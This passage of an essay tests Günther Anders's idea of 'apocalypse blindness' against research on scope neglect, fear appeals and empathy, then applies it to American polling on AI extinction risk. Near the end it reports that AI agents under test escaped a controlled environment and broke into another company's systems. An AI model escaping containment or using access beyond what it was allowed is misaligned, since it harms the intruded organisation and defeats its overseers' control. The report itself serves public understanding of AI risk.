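Anders's remark that people stop taking in what they cannot influence fits this finding well. Lifton's account could also explain it, because people can protect themselves by refusing to read about a threat they cannot affect. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give people real influence and see whether they started paying attention.

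Something like this happened in November 1982, when nine American states held referendums on a nuclear weapons freeze and voters in eight of them approved it. Most Americans had never written a letter about nuclear arms, but they were willing to vote directly on the subject. Voting takes almost no effort once a person is in the booth, so this also fits the effort explanation. It fits badly with the idea that the bomb was too large for ordinary people to respond to at all.

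### Can anyone test the belief in progress?

If Anders was right to blame apocalypse blindness on the belief in progress, we should expect people who think history improves by itself to worry less about its end, and alarm to grow when that belief declines.

American history since Anders's essay offers a rough check on his argument. Confidence in the future clearly fell during the 1970s, and in July 1979 President Carter told a television audience that most Americans expected the next five years to be worse than the last five. Yet concern about nuclear weapons stayed low until about 1980, when it rose sharply. A defender of Anders could say that the loss of confidence took some years to have an effect, but Soviet missiles and President Reagan's rhetoric explain the timing without Anders's philosophy of history.

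A comparison between countries also counts against him. In a 2015 YouGov poll, about four in ten Chinese respondents said the world was getting better, compared with fewer than one in ten Americans. Yet the Chinese participants in Coleman's study thought extinction more likely than the American participants did. This is only weak evidence, because the samples were online panels and thinking extinction likely is not the same as fearing it.

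Anders also thought that people who expected a Last Judgement were better prepared. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, about four in ten American adults said they believed humanity was living in the end times. They were somewhat less likely than other Americans to regard climate change as a very serious problem. Politics explains part of this difference, since many of them are conservative Protestants, but Anders would hardly have predicted it.

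In the splendid-future version of Schubert and colleagues' question, hope for the future made its loss matter more, which is the result that fits Anders's argument least well. But Anders meant a different belief, that progress is automatic and cannot end, and nobody seems to have tested its effect. An experimenter could test it by telling one group that a good future is certain and another that it depends on avoiding catastrophe.

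Anders made this explanation harder to test by saying that belief in progress still shaped people who no longer held it. If believers and former believers are equally blind to catastrophe, neither a poll nor a decline in optimism can show whether the belief causes the blindness. Testing that would require a comparison with a society that never held the belief.

### What would count against the diagnosis

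He often argued this way, and it leads to the most serious objection to apocalypse blindness, which is that nothing could refute it. He counted calm people as blind, and he had answers for people who said they already knew about the bomb and for people who pointed to the protests. Karl Popper similarly complained that followers of psychoanalysis could explain any behaviour by their theory. The objection also matters in practice, because a speaker who thinks every unmoved listener is blind has no reason to consider those listeners' arguments.

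When applied to individuals, the diagnosis of apocalypse blindness deserves this criticism unless whoever makes it also says what would show that a calm person is not blind. One reasonable test is to change the person's reasons for staying calm and see whether they respond. If someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely becomes concerned after accepting better evidence, they had been unconvinced. If someone who thinks action is futile joins in once there is something useful to do, they had been discouraged. Blindness is a plausible explanation only for someone who accepts the danger, knows a way to help that doesn't demand too much of them, and still does not respond.

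Anders's idea can be tested as a claim about people in general. A researcher could describe dangers to a village, a city, a country and everyone alive, all equally likely and equally expensive to reduce. Participants would say how much they would do about each danger, whether they believed the probability and whether they thought their contribution would help. If Anders is right, those who answered yes to the last two questions would do less about the largest dangers than the smallest. If they did more, he would be wrong, at least about stated choices. If they became less willing to help only when the researcher asked for money or time, that would support self-protection or a dislike of effort as the explanation.

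People have also responded to nuclear danger in the past. Americans paid a great deal of attention to Cuba during the missile crisis of 1962, without any exercises of the imagination. Anders could answer that they feared for their own lives and not for the world. That is a fair distinction, but he also said that the right kind of fear drives people into the streets on behalf of others. By that standard, some of the more than 100,000 people who gathered in Hamburg in April 1958 to protest against nuclear arms for the West German army were not blind to the danger, and that was a year before he gave the Berlin students his theses.

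## Can feeling be enlarged, and does fear lead to action?

Anders held that only trying could show whether people can enlarge their feeling. Nobody seems to have tested his stretching exercises, which is difficult because he said that nobody can describe them. Compact's *Gunther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World* adds that such growth must seem ludicrous until it happens, because only people who have made the leap can understand what they have done. But someone whose feeling had really grown ought to act or speak differently afterwards, and other people could observe that.

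Anders sounded less hopeful after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. In *Ten theses on Chernobyl*, he conceded that staying constantly aware of an invisible danger "seems to be beyond our psychological capacity". He still wanted people to grasp the danger as though it were in front of them, and to teach others the fear that goes with it.

Researchers have tried other ways of getting people to respond to large harms. Some make people feel more, while others help them give numbers their proper weight without trying to change their feelings. Anders asked for more feeling, but better judgment would help the potential victims as much.

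### Describing the burns

In *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?*, Koch and Wells describe a survey they ran with YouGov in 2018. Participants imagined that an enemy country was trying to build nuclear weapons that might one day threaten the United States, and chose between a nuclear strike and a conventional one. Some read nothing about the aftermath, some read what each kind of weapon would do to the target city's buildings and surroundings, and some read what it would do to the people there.

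Of those who read nothing, 22 percent chose the nuclear strike, compared with 14 percent of those who read about the people. The gap was much wider when participants were asked whether they would approve if the president ordered the strike. Of those who read nothing, 67 percent would have approved, compared with 35 percent of those who read the description.

Anders's explanation in the *Commandments* for why so many people accept from a president what they would not choose themselves is that they feel spared their fear because they think it is "dealt with" in another field of competence. The description of the victims seems to have made some of them stop leaving the decision to the president.

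Participants who read about the victims also felt more sympathy for them, so a page of text enlarged feeling in the ordinary sense. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022), a summary of the journal article, adds that some of this sympathy may have been self-interested, because participants also thought about the same harm happening to them. In a companion experiment, describing the risk of nuclear retaliation also lowered support.

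Some participants had also been misinformed. One chose the nuclear strike out of mercy, thinking that its victims would suffer less than those of a cruise missile. As Koch and Wells point out, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the making of the first atomic bombs, told a Senate committee in November 1945 that radiation was a pleasant way to die. Facts do help people who think nuclear weapons kill painlessly, although Anders believed that everyone already knew what the bomb would do and that more facts would not help.

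The survey does not show whether feeling can grow in proportion to the number of victims, because the researchers did not vary that number. A reader who pictures one badly burned person may respond as strongly as one who tries to picture a whole city, as Kahneman would expect from his work on the oil-soaked birds. Koch and Wells also report no later survey, so it is unclear how long the change lasted.

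### Testimony, headsets and compassion classes

Lifton hoped that hearing survivors would restore other people's feeling. Controlled experiments with Hiroshima survivors are hard to find, but a German study of other eyewitnesses gives some reason for caution. Christiane Bertram and colleagues had about 900 pupils learn about the end of East Germany by interviewing an eyewitness in class, watching one on video or reading a transcript. Pupils who met the eyewitness were more motivated and thought they had learned more, but they scored lower on the tests afterwards. This suggests that a witness can move people without helping them understand what the witness went through.

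Virtual reality has produced one of the few effects that researchers followed over time. In 2018 Fernanda Herrera, Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues had some people wear a headset and experience losing their home, trying to sleep on a bus and guarding their belongings, while others read a story and imagined being homeless. Over the next eight weeks both groups reported similar empathy, but the headset group kept more favourable attitudes towards homeless people, and more of them had signed a petition for affordable housing. When Alison Jane Martingano and colleagues pooled 43 studies in 2021, they found that virtual reality increased shared feeling, but no more than cheaper methods such as reading. Bailenson's participants also took the part of only one homeless person, which is very different from imagining a destroyed city.

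Compassion training comes closer to Anders's idea of a daily exercise. In a 2013 study by Helen Weng and colleagues, 41 adults listened to recordings at home for half an hour a day for two weeks. Half practised wishing for people's suffering to be relieved, starting with someone they loved and moving on to strangers and people they disliked. The rest practised thinking more calmly about their own troubles. Everyone then watched one player treat another unfairly in an online game, and could spend their own money to put it right. Those trained in compassion spent nearly twice as much as the others.

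The sample was tiny, and larger reviews are less encouraging. In 2018, Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil pooled randomised trials of meditation. Compassion rose only when the meditation teacher was also an author of the study, and only compared with people who had done nothing in the meantime.

Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues trained volunteers to share other people's pain, then showed them films of people suffering, and the volunteers felt worse than before. When the same volunteers learned to respond with warmth and concern instead, their mood recovered, although the films were just as distressing. Warm concern may therefore be easier to keep up for years than shared pain, which matters for anyone who takes up Anders's exercises. But it may not be what Anders wanted, since he asked for horror and mourning at the size of the deed.

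Judging by these studies, feeling can grow a little with practice. But Anders needed to know whether trained people respond more to a thousand victims than to one, and none of the studies tested that.

### One child first, then the group

Fundraisers have a simpler method. In 2013 Christopher Hsee and colleagues asked some donors how much they would give to help one needy child before asking how much they would give to help the whole group. They asked others only about the group. Those asked about one child first gave considerably more, in both hypothetical and real appeals. Hsee's explanation is that people name a sum for one child without considering how many there are, and then feel they can hardly offer the same for twenty.

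Asking people first about one child probably raises donations without making people more sensitive to numbers. In four studies with about 2,000 participants, Maximilian Maier, Lucius Caviola and colleagues varied the size of the group and sometimes led people up to it in steps. The question about one child raised the amount once, but it did not make people offer more for a larger group than for a smaller one. The donors were being consistent with their previous answer, and nothing suggests that they felt any more for the group.

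Likewise, Coleman's participants did not change their priorities after considering the loss of a city before the loss of humanity.

### Two programmes on one page

The best evidence that judgement can be improved comes from people whose job is to compare programmes. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, surveyed 191 American federal officials, most of them senior, from 22 agencies. Each official read descriptions of six imaginary programmes, such as one to support people with Alzheimer's disease, and chose the highest cost at which each would be worth funding, from less than $1,000 up to $1 billion.

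The descriptions gave the number of people reached, the result for each person and how long it lasted. Toma and Bell multiplied these to get the total years of benefit across everyone helped. They varied the details so that one version of a programme could do 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much good as another. Then they estimated the elasticity of the officials' valuations with respect to impact.

When officials saw one programme at a time, the elasticity was 0.33. For the number of people alone it was 0.24, about as low as in Carson and Mitchell's survey on drinking water. These officials were insensitive to scope despite their experience and rank. They responded more to how long the benefits lasted, perhaps because a few days and several years are easy to tell apart.

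Toma and Bell tried two aids. One showed two versions of the same programme side by side. The other was a calculator that turned each possible cost into a yearly cost per person helped, using only figures already on the page.

| What the officials saw | Elasticity | Value given to a programme with 1,000 times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 0.33 | about 10 times as much |
| One programme with the calculator | 0.53 | about 40 times as much |
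| Two versions side by side | 0.59 | about 60 times as much |
| Proportional valuation | 1 | 1,000 times as much |

The elasticity was lower, at 0.21, in a sample of 500 members of the public. Each aid again raised it by a similar amount, 0.25 for the side-by-side version and 0.17 for the calculator, according to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* Using both at once roughly doubled the gain.

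Toma and Bell explain the flat response by the difficulty of the task, without mentioning numbness. An official who can't easily say what a number of people helped is worth in dollars starts from a rough idea of what such programmes usually deserve, and moves only part of the way towards the evidence. If the official works on a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold increase counts as one equal step, and gives the two equal weight, the result is

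value = √(impact × usual value)

so the valuation grows with the square root of the impact. That is the same curve as Slovic's with an exponent of 0.5, and it arises here in someone who may feel deeply about every patient. People who were more certain of their answers responded more to impact, and so did members of the public who were better with numbers. Some of the flatness could still reflect real preferences, since an official may value launching a programme whatever its size.

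Only 13 percent of the officials invited completed the survey, and the programmes were imaginary. Toma and Bell did not test whether officials judged better once the decision aid was removed. That may not matter in practice, because an agency can print a calculator on every form, though it has no similar way to supply moral imagination. But the method works only when someone has already put the larger harm on the agenda, because a calculator does not prompt officials to look into dangers that nobody has asked about.

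### Laws for when feeling fails

Slovic drew a similar conclusion from his work on genocide. He argued that because moral feeling fails as the number of victims rises, we must rely on moral argument and international law. He wanted institutions that commit governments to a response in advance, while they can still reason calmly, because their feelings will not move them to act once the killing starts. He and legal scholars later suggested rules that would make governments deliberate and give their reasons in public, whether or not they chose to act.

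Some institutions already work this way. When the US Department of Transportation evaluates a safety rule, it multiplies the number of deaths the rule would prevent by a fixed sum, more than $13 million in recent guidance, so the hundredth life counts for as much as the first. This corresponds to an exponent of 1 on Slovic's curve, even though the staff's own feelings probably don't grow in proportion to the number of deaths.

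The psychologist Paul Bloom goes further, arguing in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what other people feel is a bad guide to helping them. He compares it to a spotlight, which shows a few people brightly and leaves everyone else in the dark. It also picks out people who are attractive, nearby or like ourselves. One of his examples is a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, in which participants heard an interview with Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for help. They could move her ahead of children who needed the help more or had waited longer. About a third of those asked to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt.

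Anders would have agreed with Bloom that people can feel with one or two others at most, but he wanted them to overcome this limit, while Bloom thinks they should stop trying. Bloom recommends "rational compassion", a general concern for people's welfare guided by reasoning about what helps. Klimecki's training results give this some support, since her volunteers could care about sufferers without sharing their pain.

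An obvious objection to Slovic's reliance on law is that people do not keep rules they feel nothing about. The Genocide Convention of 1948 already obliges the states that joined it to prevent and punish genocide. During the killings in Rwanda, American officials avoided the word "genocide", partly for fear that it would commit them to doing something. Ten years later, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Senate that genocide had taken place in Darfur, but added that this required no new action by the United States. Slovic's own theory predicts this, because if information without affect does not move people, a legal duty to strangers should not move them either.

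The Department of Transportation keeps its rule because people other than the potential victims have reasons to enforce it. Analysts apply it routinely, and industries and courts object if they don't. No such interest protected the Tutsi. So people may not need to feel in proportion to the harm when they make a decision, but somebody has to feel strongly enough to create the rule, pay for it and complain when a government ignores it. In the early 1960s, parents' alarm about radioactive strontium in children's milk and teeth helped to bring about the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The parents didn't have to enlarge their feelings to fear for their own children, and the treaty continued to protect everyone after they stopped worrying.

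There is hardly any such procedure for the decision that worried Anders most. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. The Peace Science Digest mentions that campaigners want to end this sole authority and secure a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Like Slovic's remedies, both changes would work even if the president felt nothing.

### Fear with something to do

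Campaigners who want such changes still have to rouse people. Anders thought fear would do it, but many campaigners have doubted this. According to the Digest, organisations working against nuclear weapons have avoided graphic descriptions because they believed that "people need hope" and would otherwise shut down. The Digest takes Koch and Wells's result as evidence against this belief. But Koch and Wells asked for opinions and didn't test whether readers later acted or avoided the subject.

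In 1992 the American communication scholar Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain when each reaction should occur. In this model, people who receive a warning first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

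People who think they have an effective response try to control the danger, for example by giving up smoking, while those who think they have none try to control the fear by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. Witte and colleagues turned this into a questionnaire for health workers, who subtract a person's threat score from that person's efficacy score. A positive result predicts that a stronger warning will help, and a negative one predicts that it will do harm until the person has learned what to do.

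Anders had noticed something similar in 1956, and in *La obsolescencia del hombre*, the Spanish edition of his main book, he puts it as a maxim: what I cannot do does not concern me. But Witte's powerless listener takes in the threat, feels afraid and then pushes the fear away, whereas Anders's never takes in the threat. This matters for the remedy, because a frightening speech makes powerless people worse if Witte is right but leaves them unchanged if Anders is.

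The largest review of the evidence supports frightening people more than Witte's model does. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues combined 127 papers, with 248 samples and more than 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 of a standard deviation, so about 61 percent of the people who received the frightening message scored above the average of those who did not. The effect was about twice as large when the message also said that people could do something effective. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, even when the message left this out.

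Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reached a stricter conclusion in 2013. They thought most of the literature was unfit to test the theory, so they included only the few experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Their sample of studies was small, but behaviour is a better measure than intention.

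The disagreement matters less for nuclear war than it seems to. Most of these experiments concern smoking, seat belts, cancer checks and the like, where frightened people can remove much of the danger themselves. Smokers know they could stop, even if a leaflet doesn't say so. Hardly any participants were as helpless as someone facing a nuclear arsenal, so Tannenbaum's finding that frightening people without offering a remedy does no harm may not apply to nuclear war. Participants also feared for themselves, often because of a single illness, so the studies show little about fear for the world.

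### Kansas and sixty-three countries

*The Day After*, which about a hundred million Americans watched on 20 November 1983, was in effect an unplanned experiment on fear of nuclear war. Fiske's review reported that the fright soon faded and opinions on nuclear policy did not change. Witte's model suggests an explanation, that viewers may have felt helpless. The film's characters are farmers, students and doctors in and around Kansas City, and nothing they do makes a difference. The film closes with the hope that it will inspire the nations and their leaders to avoid such a war, but it doesn't suggest anything that ordinary viewers could do. The studies cannot show that helplessness was the reason, however, because nobody compared the film with a version that recommended an action.

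President Reagan, one viewer who did have the power to act, saw the film before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that nuclear war never happened. Fear may have strengthened his wish to avoid a war, but it did not determine how he would try to do so, since a supporter of the freeze could have felt the same dread and drawn the opposite conclusion about the missiles. Reagan's language towards the Soviet Union softened within months, and in 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles. Historians also credit other causes, including the Soviet alarm over a NATO exercise that November and the arrival of Mikhail Gorbachev.

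Climate researchers have since tested fear on a larger scale than anyone attempted in 1983. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell, Jay Van Bavel and colleagues (2024) compared eleven short interventions with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort at a tedious task. Participants had to find particular numbers on pages full of them, and each page they finished paid for planting a tree.

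One intervention, which presented frightening information about the effects of climate change, increased sharing by 12.1 percent, more than any other. But no intervention made people plant more trees, and several made them plant fewer, perhaps because participants had already lost patience during the intervention. Negative emotion therefore increased sharing, which takes a second, but not tree planting, the one task that took work. The effects of all the interventions were small, and mostly limited to people who already believed in climate change.

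Two of the milder results come close to Anders's exercise in widening the sense of time. In the main book, he quotes a Molussian saying that one should greet the unborn as if they were one's neighbours. Vlasceanu's participants did something similar: they wrote a letter to a member of the next generation, to be read in 2055, about what they were doing to keep the planet habitable. This raised support for climate policies by 2.6 percent, more than any other intervention. Making climate change seem closer and more personal raised belief the most, by 2.3 percent. Both effects were in the direction Anders expected, but very small, and nobody measured whether they remained a month later.

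These findings support Anders's marks of the right fear to different degrees. The letter suggests that loving concern for future people can win support for policies, but it appealed more to care and responsibility than to fear. People who share a warning with acquaintances run a small risk of the ridicule he wanted them not to mind. The mark that matters most to a campaigner is that fear should drive people into the streets, and the evidence is against this unless people also know what to do there.

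### Treating the catastrophe as certain

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who drew on Anders, thinks that people fail to act because they know about a catastrophe without believing in it. While it is only possible, they treat it as one of many things that may never happen. Hentschel (2022), in *Stretches of imagination at the end of times*, sums up Dupuy's "enlightened doomsaying" as the demand that people believe what they know about a catastrophe in order to prevent it. Dupuy proposes that they imagine the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, look back from it and ask what they should have done.

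This makes some psychological sense. Anyone who adopted Dupuy's attitude would pass the threshold at which Coleman's participants said preventing extinction should come first. Reassurance can also weaken motivation. In 2016 Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that an optimistic message about progress on carbon emissions made people see climate change as less risky, which was associated with less willingness to act.

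But if the catastrophe is certain, there is no point in trying to avert it, and if people do avert it, it was not certain. Dupuy therefore leaves a small uncertainty in the fixed future, enough for people to hope that the disaster will not happen. He thinks nuclear deterrence has worked in a similar way, because leaders saw annihilation as a fate they might set off by accident and so kept well away from it. The idea may suit a philosopher or a head of state, but an ordinary listener is more likely to hear only that the disaster is coming.

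Hentschel's own examples show the risk. In September 2021 seven young climate activists calling themselves the "last generation" went on hunger strike near the German parliament. She reads this as a way of saying both that the disaster has arrived and that there is still time. Jem Bendell, a British professor of sustainability, tells people that the collapse of most societies within decades is likely, inevitable or already happening. He and others who share this view describe an awakening and grief, after which they stop trying to save the earth and prepare to live through the collapse. Bendell's readers may believe what they know as firmly as Dupuy could wish, but in Witte's terms they no longer believe that prevention would work. Those who prepare for collapse are still acting, though not in the way Dupuy hoped.

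Anders's Noah avoids this better than Dupuy does. In Hentschel's retelling, before going home he tells his neighbours that there is still time. The carpenter and the roofer come to his door, followed by a steersman and many others. He has frightened them as thoroughly as he could, but he has also given them something to do and a place to go.

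## Does apocalypse blindness describe public attitudes to AI risk?

People who hear that AI might end humanity are being asked to fear an event with no precedent, whereas Noah's neighbours knew what a flood was. They may also stay calm simply because they do not believe the warning. Pollsters have recently asked Americans many questions about AI and human extinction, so we can roughly estimate how many accept the danger and still feel almost nothing about it.

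### How the ideas reached AI

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, used research on errors of judgement to examine threats to all of humanity. He reasoned that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so if people do destroy it, they will probably do so by mistake, and psychologists know a lot about mistakes.

His account of scope neglect is close to Slovic's. People cannot feel a thousand times the grief of one funeral, so when the possible death toll rises from ten million to a hundred million, they do not become ten times as determined to prevent it. Unlike Anders, he thought the response keeps rising, but so slowly that experimenters have to multiply the harm many times over to detect the increase.

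Yudkowsky suggested that extinction affects people differently. The worst catastrophes in recorded history killed tens of millions of people. He thought that at much larger numbers people switch to a "different mode of thinking", in which someone who would never hurt a child might say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. Later surveys offer little support for this. Few of Coleman's participants said extinction would be good, and most of Schubert's, when asked the plain question, did not treat it as a separate category. Yudkowsky may have been describing people who enjoy debating such things, whom he probably met more often than pollsters do.

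He also warned his readers against using a list of biases as a weapon. Anyone who knows enough biases can find one to pin on any opponent, so they should first show that the opponent has the facts wrong. The same warning applies to Anders's use of apocalypse blindness.

Writers who apply Anders to AI mostly take up a different idea of his, Promethean shame, the embarrassment people feel before machines that seem better made than they are. Kravcenko suggests in an opinion article on the AI boom that forecasts of both salvation and collapse expose a crumbling faith in being human. Political Theology Network's *Günther Anders as Prophet* compares AI with the machines that dazzled people in the 1950s. But a person can feel inferior to a machine without being blind to its dangers, or vice versa.

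The gap between what people can make and what they can imagine is closer to apocalypse blindness. *Technological Totalitarianism*, published by Political Theology Network, begins with the hope of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, for an AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most fields. It argues that such products outgrow people's ability to imagine the consequences of their actions. *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, from the same publisher, quotes Anders, who wrote in 1980 that computers could produce more data in a second than a thousand men could in a thousand hours.

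*Fear of AI is nothing new*, a blog essay, notes that technology leaders promise extraordinary wealth but can't give details. It suggests that this vagueness may be inherent in technological change rather than a deliberate deception. Gerard Lojacono (2025) is more fatalistic in *Günther Anders, de visionario de la tecnología a ‘sembrador de pánico’*, concluding that if people can use something to do harm, sooner or later they will. In a Cambridge dissertation, Hecker criticises scholars of existential risk for sidelining the philosophical problems that Heidegger, Arendt and Anders had uncovered, and finds those problems especially pressing in fears about AI.

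These claims are mostly about technology and the people who build it. Whether the public is blind to the danger is a separate question. The essays offer interpretations, and the polls provide some evidence.

### How far the comparison with the bomb goes

Anders's description fits the development of AI quite well. Developers train systems whose abilities they partly discover afterwards, and some admit that they cannot predict what stronger ones will do. The work is also divided among many people. One designs chips, another writes example answers for the system to learn from, another sells the finished service to a bank, and each can be conscientious without asking where it all leads. No one has even as vague a picture of the outcome as the smoke and rubble that Anders thought people saw when they imagined a destroyed city.

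But the makers of the hydrogen bomb could calculate its blast and had the ruins of two cities to study. In Anders's view, they lacked any feeling for the result. AI developers who cannot foresee the effects of their work lack the knowledge too. Anders's diagnosis concerns people who know something without comprehending it, and much of what people would need to know about AI is not yet known.

The mechanism is also disputed. The usual argument is that AI will begin to improve itself, that this will produce a superintelligence far beyond human ability, and that its goals will be fatal to us. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) challenges each step, and *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) examines the argument's unstated assumptions.

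The timing of the threat also differs. According to Compact, Anders thought the bomb made every moment one in which the final disaster could come, whereas warnings about AI mostly concern systems that nobody has built yet. People also use AI for everyday tasks such as writing letters, and the hydrogen bomb had no such personal use. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post in which 57 percent of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50 percent said it was good for them personally.

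### Belief and worry

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, warns against polls that anyone can join. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but the Pew Research Center found 3 percent when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. Roser compared five surveys with random samples, and in each one more people were negative about AI than positive. In Pew's, from June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. An earlier review of British and American surveys, GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, found mixed evidence on whether more people were negative than positive.

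People can be uneasy about AI without believing that it could kill everyone. In the ABC and Washington Post poll, which used a random sample, 33 percent saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. In September, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Roughly a third of Americans say that AI seriously threatens human survival.

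In the October poll, the share who saw a high risk was 73 percent for AI hacking into secure computers, 65 percent for the loss of many jobs, 54 percent for greater inequality and 33 percent for extinction. The low figure for extinction, the largest harm, need not be a sign of apocalypse blindness. The pollsters asked how great the risk was, and AI hacking had been in the news all summer, so people could sensibly think it more likely than extinction.

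Words like "high" are also hard to interpret. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent, like the median American in Coleman's study, can call that risk high, just as most of us would call a 5 percent chance of a plane crash high.

In these polls, about as many people worry about AI risk as believe in it, whereas numbness would leave many believers unworried. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll, found that 38 percent of people were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 35 percent were somewhat concerned, and 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The 38 percent is almost the same as the 37 percent in Politico's poll who saw at least a significant risk. YouGov (2023) found that 44 percent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 46 percent were concerned that it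 would. These polls used different samples and wordings, so the match may be partly luck, but they show no sign of a large group that believes in the danger and is not worried by it.

But telling an interviewer that you are concerned is easy. The word is also ambiguous, because people may be concerned about something they think likely or something they think very unlikely but terrible. Pollsters learn more by asking how much people worry in daily life. In 2023, researchers estimated that 72 percent of American adults worried little or not at all about AI, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. Yet 22 percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within fifty years. This resembles what Fiske found about nuclear war, and it is the best evidence for something like numbing. The estimates predate most of the events that have since put AI in the headlines,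 so newer ones would be useful.

People seem more worried about what AI will do to others than to themselves. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that two thirds see a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs, but only 27 percent of workers, up seven points in a year, worry that technology could make their own job obsolete. This is a weak form of the fear for the world that Anders wanted, though it may also just reflect people's usual optimism about their own prospects.

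Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears is further evidence against the idea that big dangers fail to register. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports the 2026 results, from 1,221 adults surveyed in April. Corrupt officials ranked first, with 61.1 percent afraid or very afraid, followed by American involvement in another world war at 58 percent. Harm from AI to the political process was third at 51.9 percent, just ahead of a loved one falling seriously ill (51.8 percent). Probably nobody dreads a damaged election as much as a child's illness, so these percentages measure how many people are afraid but give little indication of how afraid they are.

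### What people put first

Americans rarely see AI as the top national priority. Gallup regularly asks them to name the country's most important problem, and in the summer of 2026 the economy and the government dominated the answers, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities before the November elections. Shepard's *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (2026) gives a similar list for May.

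Most Americans do want action on AI risk. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed them down. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it. In total, 77 percent in Quinnipiac's poll wanted companies to stop or slow down. The nuclear freeze had as large a majority in the early 1980s, but few of its supporters campaigned for it.

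Numbing could explain why such broad support comes with so little urgency, but so could a sense of powerlessness. Seventy-four percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 49 percent in the October poll trusted neither party to handle AI. A voter who expects both parties to fail has little reason to choose between them on AI. Other voters are paying more for fuel because of a war, and may reasonably want that dealt with first.

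Data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, have become an election issue. In the October poll, 72 percent opposed a new one in their own community. A data centre is near and noisy, and Anders would say it is small enough to take in. A town can also refuse to have one. His theory of feeling and his remarks on powerlessness therefore both predict this opposition. Testing them separately would require an AI danger that people can easily picture but cannot influence, or the reverse.

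### The events of 2026

In a conversation The Argument published before that summer, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make the public care about AI's dangers. Later events partly tested this. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a controlled environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September, a researcher at Anthropic resigned, saying that AI might be on a path to wipe out humanity, and Amodei and the heads of other companies called for slower development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 percent said they had followed the news of these calls, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

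A poll taken after the attack can show a change in opinion only if pollsters asked the same question before it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent, the highest since the series began in March. With 1,277 respondents, a three-point rise could easily be due to chance, and the August poll also came after the attack. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and 55 percent said more harm in March and 53 percent in September.

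Fear of extinction seems to have changed more. In YouGov's polling, 46 percent of Americans were concerned in April 2023, when the series began, and 43 percent were that November. A late-2024 survey with nearly the same wording found 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. By September 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both shares are above the late-2024 figure for the whole country, so concern must have risen in between, unless moderates became much less concerned.

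Some of the rise probably came in 2026. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, a survey from before the summer, found that 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Anyone concerned that AI would do so should logically have been concerned about "a technology" too, so the share concerned about AI should have been no higher than 41 percent. But people who are asked only one of these questions don't answer so consistently, and the word "AI" may have worried some who weren't worried about technology in general.

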